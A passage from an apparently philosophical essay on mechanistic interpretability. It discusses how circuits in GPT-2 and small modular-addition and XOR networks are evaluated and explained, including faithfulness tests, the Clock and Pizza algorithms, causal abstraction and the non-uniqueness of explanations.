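Baumgartner and Casini quote Craver's standard that a good explanation should describe "all and only" the relevant components and their organisation. The revised test cannot show that an explanation meets this standard, because a component that fails the test may still be relevant. Wang and colleagues developed three measures that apply to a whole circuit, two of which closely match Craver's "all" and "only".

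F(M) is the model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the same average when the researcher ablates every head outside the circuit C. The first measure, faithfulness, is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half the mechanism, because a network may have two separate routes that each produce the answer, and the circuit may contain only one of them.

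Completeness corresponds to "all". If the circuit includes everything relevant, then removing the same heads K from the circuit and from the whole model should do equal damage:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K within C

In the example with two routes, removing the known route leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still works through the other route, so the gap is large. Nobody can check every set, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for sets with large gaps by adding heads to K one at a time to widen the gap. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and something relevant is missing from it. The sets that exposed the failure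 mixed heads from several classes and did not suggest what was missing.

Minimality corresponds to "only". For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v along with K gives a substantially different score than removing K alone. This condition resembles a principle that Baumgartner and Gebharter regard as uncontroversial: a part that makes no difference under any circumstances is not a component. All the heads passed, but for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and a stricter one would produce a smaller circuit.

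The eight backup name movers explain why minimality allows the removal of other heads first. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail, because other heads compensated. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, while the rest vary, with some attending equally to both names. The negative name movers also lowered the right answer's score less than before, and one began to raise it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, but they did not test this.

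A biologist who removes one of an animal's kidneys has a similar problem. The other kidney compensates, so the concentration of the blood hardly changes, although the missing kidney was part of the mechanism that regulates it. Craver and colleagues use this example to show why their test can miss real components. Someone who only ablated the name movers and looked at the answer would likewise have concluded that these heads hardly matter. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake because path patching had already measured the heads' direct effect on the output, before later heads could compensate.

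The backup heads are less clearly components. Both kidneys normally work, while the backup heads contribute little until something removes the name movers. An explanation of how an undamaged GPT-2 chooses "Mary" could leave out most of the backup heads with little loss, but they are essential if the phenomenon includes how GPT-2 still chooses "Mary" after losing some of its heads. The completeness test removes heads, so it favours circuits that explain the behaviour of a damaged model, which users never encounter.

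Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three heads with diffuse attention. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, a closer match to the model than the full circuit achieved. It was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the two did about equally badly in the search for bad cases. Ranking the circuits by faithfulness alone would thus put the less complete one first. More than one circuit can pass such tests, so a good score does not show that a circuit is the only correct one.

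### How the choice of ablation affects the score

The scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues express faithfulness as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

100 × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the model)

They list six choices involved in calculating this number, including which units to ablate, what to replace their activations with, and whether to ablate at every word or only some. No two of the seven earlier studies they compare made all the same choices. When they varied the choices for known circuits, small, reasonable-looking changes often led to significantly different scores.

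Wang and colleagues describe the indirect-object circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they measured its 87% faithfulness by ablating whole heads. The heads in the circuit could still influence one another through connections that the diagram leaves out. The score is therefore evidence that these heads are nearly enough for the task, but not that they need only the connections shown. They used path patching to test many of the connections one by one, but did not test whether those connections are enough together.

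Dewey (2024), in *Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour*, points out that mechanist philosophers have worked far more on which parts are relevant than on which relations between them are. Barn owls, for example, locate a sound partly by the tiny delay between its arrival at one ear and the other. Nerve fibres of matching length carry the signals from both sides and so preserve the delay. A list of the right cells would not explain how the owl finds the sound if it left out how the fibres connect them.

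The direction of the experiment also matters. A researcher can run the original prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run a three-name prompt and restore the circuit's original activations. Both are meant to test whether the circuit is enough to perform the task. But in the second, the restored information can spread through connections that aren't part of the circuit, so other components may contribute to the result.

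Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. If researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with averages from three-name prompts, those activations can still supply the information that a name should come next. If they use zeros instead, the circuit has to supply that information. Neither score is wrong, but they measure different things. Reporting that a circuit is "87% faithful" therefore means little unless the researchers also state what they removed and what they put in its place.

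MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits on the indirect-object task and three others. The best methods either used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters or used optimisation to learn which connections to keep. A separate part of the benchmark tests methods for locating the variables a model computes with, and there sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. The circuit-finding results help researchers decide where to look, but they do not replace the experiments that showed what the name movers and S-inhibition heads do.

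Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards for judging such results as still evolving and propose a unified framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

### Sentences outside the templates

Wang and colleagues used their account to predict a failure. If GPT-2 finds the recipient by excluding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives away a bottle of milk, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the failure.

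The result is good evidence that GPT-2 relies on detecting repetition. It also suggests that the name "indirect object identification" overstates what the circuit does. A person who understands the sentence knows that John is giving the milk to someone else, however often Mary's name has appeared. In the templates, the recipient is always the name that occurs once, so finding the unrepeated name gives the same answer as finding the indirect object.

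The three-step procedure also can't fully explain GPT-2's behavior. On the new prompts, it would discard both names and have nothing left to output, yet GPT-2 still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern their analysis doesn't cover. They also acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

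Even on prompts much like the originals, GPT-2 small's success rate depends on how answers are scored. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model answered 79.7% of the paper's indirect-object prompts correctly, far below the 99.3% in the original study. The prompts may differ, and the scoring may too. Wang and colleagues' figure only requires the model to rate the right name as more likely than the wrong one, while a stricter measure would count any answer other than the right name as a mistake. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between the two names might explain few of the failures on a stricter measure.

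Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should make more use of purely behavioural experiments, which many in the field see as competing with looking inside the model. Studying behaviour can show what needs explaining and narrow down which mechanisms could produce it. They recommend systematically examining edge cases and patterns of failure, and testing for behavioural signs of a particular algorithm, none of which researchers do when they only report a high average score on one kind of prompt.

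For the indirect-object circuit, such a study could vary how often each name occurs, add a third person, replace the second "John" with "he", or use a sentence in which the person whose name is repeated receives the drink. The last change should make a model fail predictably if it only avoids repeated names, but not if it keeps track of who gives what to whom. Some of these experiments need no access to the network's activations, and researchers would learn from the results which behaviour the 26 heads are supposed to explain.

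## A network that learned modular addition

The GPT-2 study left open which behaviour its circuit explains. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on a task with an exact mathematical definition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose modular addition, where a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 on a 12-hour clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

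With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on 30% of them. It had a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The network must have learned a general procedure, because it could not have memorised answers to questions it had never seen.

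Nanda and colleagues write that a mechanistic explanation "aims to reverse engineer the mechanisms of the network", usually by finding circuits. Their study is the clearest example of the reverse-engineering reading of "mechanistic", because its main result is an algorithm a person can carry out by hand.

### Addition by rotation

The network receives each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. According to Nanda and colleagues, it learns the following procedure:

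1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number a gets the angle 2πka/p, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart successive numbers are.
2. Add the two angles, x and y, with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). A cosine is never greater than 1, and this one reaches 1 only for the right answer.
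4. Do the same for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

To find 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, divide the circle into seven steps of about 51.4°. The number 3 is then at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The identities give

cos(154.3° + 257.1°) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(154.3° + 257.1°) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

The point with this cosine and sine is at 51.4°, which is the position of the number 1. The two angles add up to 411.4°, or one full turn and 51.4° more, just as 8 is one more than 7. The scores for all seven answers are:

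| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer but differ elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. If p is 113 and k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

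### Evidence from the weights and ablations

A Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embeddings, the weights that turn each label into a list of numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had more than negligible strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. A network that stored its answers one by one would be unlikely to have such a regular pattern.

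The weights from the neurons to the 113 possible answers also fit the algorithm. They can be approximated using ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' size. The cosine and sine of the summed angle account for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along these directions. A weighted sum of the step 3 scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores.

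Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%.
- Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Removing those directions made the network worse than random guessing.
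- Most neurons follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with such formulas increased the loss by 3% and did not affect accuracy.

The original loss was already tiny, so the percentages describe very small changes. But the two kinds of removal had very different effects, which is good evidence that the network uses the five frequencies, and not the others, to compute its answers. In the GPT-2 study, by comparison, removing everything outside the circuit reduced performance somewhat.

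The evidence shows that the network represents numbers as points on circles at the beginning of the procedure and that the summed angle is present in the neurons' activations by the end. The evidence is weaker on how the network computes that angle, since a network might combine two points on a circle in more than one way.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks that learn this task always find the same algorithm. They trained small transformers with p = 59, including a standard one and one with constant attention, which always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both learned to place numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they combined the points differently. They called the standard network's procedure, described above, the Clock, and the other the Pizza.

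The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines. A standard transformer can do this in its attention layer, where the weights depend on the input. With constant attention, the network can only add the two points together before they reach the neurons. The Pizza algorithm makes use of this sum:

1. Find the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle.
2. Find the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line.
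3. Choose the answer that belongs to that line.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is at 205.7°, halfway between 154.3° and 257.1°. Doubling this angle gives 411.4°, which is the position of 1. For 0 + 1, the midpoint is at 25.7°, on the same line but on the other side of the centre, and doubling that angle also gives 1. This procedure needs only something like an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, so the network doesn't have to multiply the inputs.

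The disadvantage is that midpoints near the centre give a weak signal. The Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor depends on the difference between the two inputs. The following pairs all give the answer 1 modulo 7, but the Pizza's scores for it vary:

| Pair | Difference | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
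|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

If two points are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza fails. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network makes up for such weaknesses by using several circles. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of the answers right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% with three.

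They developed two tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first, distance irrelevance, measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference. It is low when the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. The second, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each of the two input points. If a network adds the points, the responses match because adding treats both alike. If it multiplies them, the response to one point depends on where the other is. The match was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

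Zhong and colleagues also isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network and checked how well each formula predicted the resulting scores. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues found that a small change in a network's width, or in how freely its attention could respond to the input, could switch which of the two algorithms it learned. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

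### Are these one algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about working out a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

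McCracken and colleagues propose that neurons do something similar but less exact. Each neuron is active when the answer is in a group of numbers that lie close together on the neuron's circle. Numbers that are close together at one frequency may be far apart at another, so several frequencies together single out the answer. This account predicts that a network needs only a few frequencies, with the number growing with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of the Clock type, the Pizza type and a simpler type without attention.

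In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard and constant-attention networks run the same algorithm, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise in practice. They examined two of the original trained networks, one of each type, and looked at the total input that neurons sharing a frequency receive for every pair of numbers. In both networks, the pairs filled a disc, as midpoints do. If the standard network had already added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would have landed on the same point of a circle. Comparisons across hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

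This is good evidence that the original contrast was overstated, but weaker evidence that the networks are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call them "nearly" the same. The two types of network differed by 0.78 on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 on distance irrelevance, where 0 means that the two sets of results have the same distribution. Neither test could always identify a single network's type. In the standard networks, a few neurons also received a signal that requires multiplication, so attention does make a Clock-like contribution, though apparently a small one.

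One could test how much attention matters by fixing a trained standard network's attention at its average. Accuracy should collapse if the network relies on attention to multiply, but many answers should still be correct if it mostly adds the two points.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a network can get the right answer by adding. They studied networks without attention, mostly with p = 23. Each neuron has one frequency k and a phase φ, which is its starting angle on the circle. Writing w for 2πk/p, the neuron's input is proportional to

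cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The right-hand side contains half the summed angle, and its first factor shrinks the signal in the same way as in the Pizza. He and colleagues found that the neuron's outgoing weight for answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), where the doubled phase compensates for the halved angle. A single neuron also raises the scores of some wrong answers, but the phases are almost evenly spaced around the circle, so these errors largely cancel when the neurons' outputs are added, and the right answer gets the highest score. He and colleagues proved a version of this result for neurons that square their input, but their experiments used neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

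Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. Later, He and colleagues replied that earlier work, including Nanda's, did not fully explain how the neurons' contributions combine. In the mechanists' terms, the earlier account identified the parts but did not fully explain their organisation.

Researchers have not yet settled on a common description. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes the addition network as running the Clock. All of these studies found that the networks they examined use waves of several frequencies and favour the answer at which the waves line up. Researchers disagree about how the networks combine the two numbers, and about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. The Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms only if the description includes how the numbers are combined,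 and it is then an empirical question whether any trained network runs the Clock.

### The findings on Marr's levels

| Marr's level | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Computational theory | The networks compute a + b modulo p. |
| Representation and algorithm | Numbers become angles, and the network combines several frequencies. The Clock and the Pizza are more detailed accounts at this level, and the approximate remainder theorem is a less detailed one. |
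| Physical realisation | None of the studies covers the processors. They assign steps to attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the running program. |

The Clock and the Pizza show that one computation can have two algorithms. An algorithm can also be used for more than one computation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo p turn the problem into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The exponents, called discrete logarithms, go round in a circle as numbers do in modular addition.

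Earlier researchers thought that multiplication networks were much harder to interpret because their activations seemed to contain every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, they seemed this way because researchers had broken them down into waves suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication reveals only a few frequencies. The case supports the pluralists' view that the best way to divide up a network depends on the phenomenon, but it also shows that a poor choice can hide the network's parts.

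### What the algorithm adds to behaviour

As with Marr's cash register, a network's answers alone can't show which algorithm it uses. But the algorithm affects what happens when someone changes the network. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero when the two inputs differed by certain amounts, as expected if it used the Pizza algorithm.

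The constitutive explanation of the network also helped researchers produce a historical one, of how it learned the algorithm. The network's answers to new questions barely improved for thousands of training steps, then suddenly got better. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the algorithm used, so they could remove them from earlier versions of the network and measure the loss on the training questions. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing them raised the loss more and more, so the network was gradually coming to rely on them. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites the case to show that mechanistic interpretability can help explain how networks learn an algorithm, as well as what they do afterwards.

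Reverse engineering did not answer Marr's question of why the device computes this function. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that most commentators overlook this question, and that the answer usually lies in the environment. One of their examples is a group of brain cells that receives signals about how fast the eyes should move and integrates them over time to get the position the eyes should reach. The cells integrate because the change in an eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so a network that multiplied or factorised the signals would send the eyes to the wrong place.

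The addition network has no such environment. It computes sums modulo 113 because Nanda and colleagues chose that task and trained the network to make fewer errors on it. Analyzing the weights would not reveal that reason. Something like Bechtel and Shagrir's answer works for the narrower question of why circles suit the task. Rotations combine the way numbers do in modular addition, since both return to the start after a full cycle.

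The studies also leave out the physical form, which matters only for questions such as how long a sum takes.

### Is an algorithm a mechanism?

If recovering an algorithm counts as describing a mechanism, the reverse-engineering reading of "mechanistic" is a special case of the causal-mechanistic one. If it doesn't, a study could succeed on one reading and fail on the other. Philosophers have had much the same dispute about psychology, where researchers often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, a method called functional analysis.

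In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. Piccinini explains in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, that if this is right, psychology does not have a separate kind of explanation, because it describes aspects of the same mechanisms as neuroscience.

On this view, the four-step procedure for modular addition is a sketch until researchers say which parts of the network carry out each step. Nanda and colleagues filled in much of this sketch. The embeddings place the numbers on circles, the attention heads and neurons combine them, and the output weights score the answers. But "combine" is partly a filler term. Researchers later disagreed about this step and made progress by examining the neurons' inputs. This history supports Piccinini and Craver's advice to look for the missing structure, whether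 or not they are right that every functional analysis is a sketch.

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that a functional explanation can be complete without such details. Mechanists say that only a description of real parts lets us tell a how-actually explanation from a how-possibly one. Weiskopf replies that this distinction is about how much evidence supports a model, and that the evidence need not concern parts. Suppose a psychologist explains a child's ability to divide in terms of the abilities to copy, multiply and add numbers. The psychologist can test whether the child has these abilities and uses them to divide without locating any of them in the brain.

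Weiskopf adds that good psychological models may contain elements that match no single part of the brain. One model of object recognition has separate stages for detecting edges, corners and simple shapes, but the brain may have no separate region for each. The model can still be correct if the brain as a whole carries out the stages in the right causal order. Weiskopf calls this way of dividing up a system functional abstraction.

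In the addition network, too, no single neuron holds "the angle of the sum". At frequency 14, the angle depends on a group of 44 neurons, and other groups hold it at other frequencies. But researchers identified these groups and the directions in their activations, then tested the directions by ablation. Mechanists can accept such a group of neurons as a part, so the circuit is an easier case for them than Weiskopf's examples, in which the elements of the model may overlap only partly with the parts of the brain.

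According to Povich, who defends the mechanists against Weiskopf, both of them think that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and helps them control the phenomenon. They disagree about which models can do this. The four steps alone are enough to answer some of these questions about the addition network. We can predict from them that using fewer frequencies will make the right answer harder to distinguish from wrong ones, but not what removing a particular attention head will do, because the steps don't include attention heads.

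Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, also defends functional explanation, arguing that it can have explanatory force even when nothing is known about the underlying neural details. Distance irrelevance is a useful test of this claim because it relies only on the network's output scores. Someone who had never looked inside a network could use it to argue that the network uses the Pizza algorithm, much as psychologists infer mental steps from how long people take to answer. The scores do reflect the Pizza's dependence on the difference between the inputs, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the scores don't reliably separate the two types of network. Barrett could reply that this evidence was simply too weak, and that better behavioural evidence might have been enough.

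*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the dispute may come down to whether tasks depend on mechanisms. Adding two angles does not seem to depend on one, since mathematics defines it without reference to any network. The four steps would then count as an explanation in their own right.

Bechtel and Shagrir take a position in between. They treat Marr's levels as different questions about a mechanism, so an account of the algorithm helps explain the mechanism and is not a poor substitute for its details. It adds a description of how the parts are organised. In many cells, for example, two genes suppress each other. Biologists have shown that this arrangement can act as a switch that turns on at a high level of some signal and off only at a much lower one. The result holds for a wide range of components, and a list of the molecules in one cell would not reveal it.

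The addition studies contain two principles of this kind. Evenly spaced phases make the neurons' errors cancel, and a few different frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the rest. Someone could know all the weights of one network without noticing either principle, and both apply to networks with quite different weights. Bechtel and Shagrir also warn that the details still matter, because not every set of parts can carry out a given algorithm. For example, a network with constant attention can't multiply its inputs in the attention layer, so it has to use something like the Pizza algorithm.

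The choice between these views makes little difference to whether research on this circuit is mechanistic, because researchers have both an algorithm and evidence about the parts that carry it out. It matters more to what they can conclude when they find the same algorithm in two networks. On Weiskopf's view, one explanation may already cover both. Piccinini and Craver would say that the networks share a sketch, and that researchers still have to find out whether the same kinds of parts fill it in. Anyone who wants to repair or modify a network needs to know what its parts do, since editing the attention heads could disable a network that multiplies there but do little to one that only adds there.

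## One small network, many circuits

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza was about whether two trained networks run different algorithms. A single network can also fit more than one algorithm, even if it has only six neurons. Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, the following network computes it:

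- First layer: p = f(a − b), q = f(b − a), r = f(a + b − 1)
- Second layer: s = f(p + q + r), t = f(r)
- Output: y = f(s − t), where any number above zero counts as 1

| a, b | p | q | r | s | t | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One account of the network, the not-both account, is that it computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Neuron s holds the value of a OR b, and t holds the value of a AND b. The one-sided account is that the network computes (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), and p and q hold the two bracketed values.

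### Swapping one value

Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs, but so do some accounts that are wrong about the network. Suppose someone proposes that the network computes a OR b in s and a AND b in t, then outputs 1 if the two values differ. This mismatch account also gives the right output for every input.

An interchange intervention can expose the mistake. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a source and a base, and patches one value from the source run into the base run. They then make the same swap in the proposed algorithm to predict the network's output, and check whether the two outputs agree.

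If the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1), and we swap t, then s is 0 and t is 1, so the network outputs f(−1) = 0. The not-both account predicts 0, because a OR b is still false. The mismatch account predicts 1, because s and t differ. Ordinary inputs cannot reveal the mismatch account's error, because t is never 1 while s is 0.

The not-both and one-sided accounts pass every such test. Whatever inputs s and t come from, y is above zero only if s is 1 and t is 0. If the researcher swaps p or q instead, r raises s and t by the same amount, so it cancels out and y equals p + q. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Both accounts score 100% on the 16 pairs for each variable.

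### Causal abstraction

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons, and an algorithm can be written as a much smaller one. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that for every intervention i in the chosen set

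τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

In other words, a researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm, and the outcome is the same. For the not-both account, τ takes a OR b from s, a AND b from t, and the answer from y. It does not use p, q or r.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not always show where each variable is in the network. Locating the variables requires an alignment, which assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable and leaves the remaining neurons unassigned. Interchange tests use only values that arise on real inputs, so they would never set s to 7, for example. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore treats passing these tests as weaker than agreement under arbitrary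 interventions.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers this relation as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers already know every low-level detail of a network but can't understand it, so they look for a simpler algorithm that is faithful to those details. Causal abstraction defines faithfulness precisely and allows for degrees of it. Geiger and colleagues also use it to describe path patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods in the same terms.

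If they are right, the causal-mechanistic and reverse-engineering readings of "mechanistic" largely coincide, because the result is an algorithm that is tested causally. The definition is also compatible with pluralism about decomposition. Williams and colleagues credit it with formalising the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions can serve different goals. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that, in practice, researchers who study large models look for approximate abstractions.

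### What it takes to implement an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the idea to the older question of what makes it true that a physical system carries out a particular computation. In one example, a task from psychology, a child or an animal sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the relation in one pair (same or different) is also the relation in the other. A natural algorithm compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results.

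Researchers trained neural networks on a version of this task and looked for the algorithm inside them. They found the algorithm's variables after rotating the activations, but not in separate groups of neurons. Rotating the activations means describing them along new axes. With two neurons, for example, the new axes might be their sum and their difference.

Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation, a one-to-one redescription of the system's states, before assigning parts to variables. Their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", is that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some translation. They are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient.

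They give an example that makes this hard to accept. Suppose a system works out whether the first pair of pictures matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four pictures at once. It never compares the second pair on its own, but an observer can recover that comparison, because the second pair matches exactly when the system's two results agree. With this translation, the system counts as implementing the natural algorithm. But to change the recovered variable, an experimenter has to alter how the system computes its answer, because there is no stored value to overwrite. Many people would say the system doesn't use the algorithm at all.

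### An exhaustive search

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways.

Starting from circuits, they ran each part of the network that connects the inputs to the output as if it were a complete network, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

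Starting from algorithms, the researchers took two formulas for XOR and searched all groups of neurons for places where the formulas' variables would pass every interchange test. They found 159 such places, including at least one for each formula.

The total of 45,543 overstates the problem, because the labels only had to fit activations on ordinary inputs. Méloux and colleagues list 24 sets of labels for one circuit in a second network. Two of these sets differ only in the output gate, and the two gates disagree only on a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. Like the mismatch account, one of these sets might fail an interchange test. The circuits did not have to be minimal either, so some of the 85 may be others with a spare neuron added. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring smaller circuits would solve the problem, and ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason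 to reject an entirely different explanation.

The 159 placements are stronger evidence of non-uniqueness because they passed intervention tests. But some formulas differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas on the second network, and four fitted. One is "at least one and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)", which looks like the same idea in different notation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps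 because the network had less spare capacity.

Nobody can search a language model this way. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

### A map that does the work

The search assigned variables to neurons, but language model researchers usually also allow a translation between activations and variables. In distributed alignment search, they train this translation by adjusting a rotation of the activations until swaps inside the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

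Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any one-to-one function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction, as measured by interchange interventions, of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
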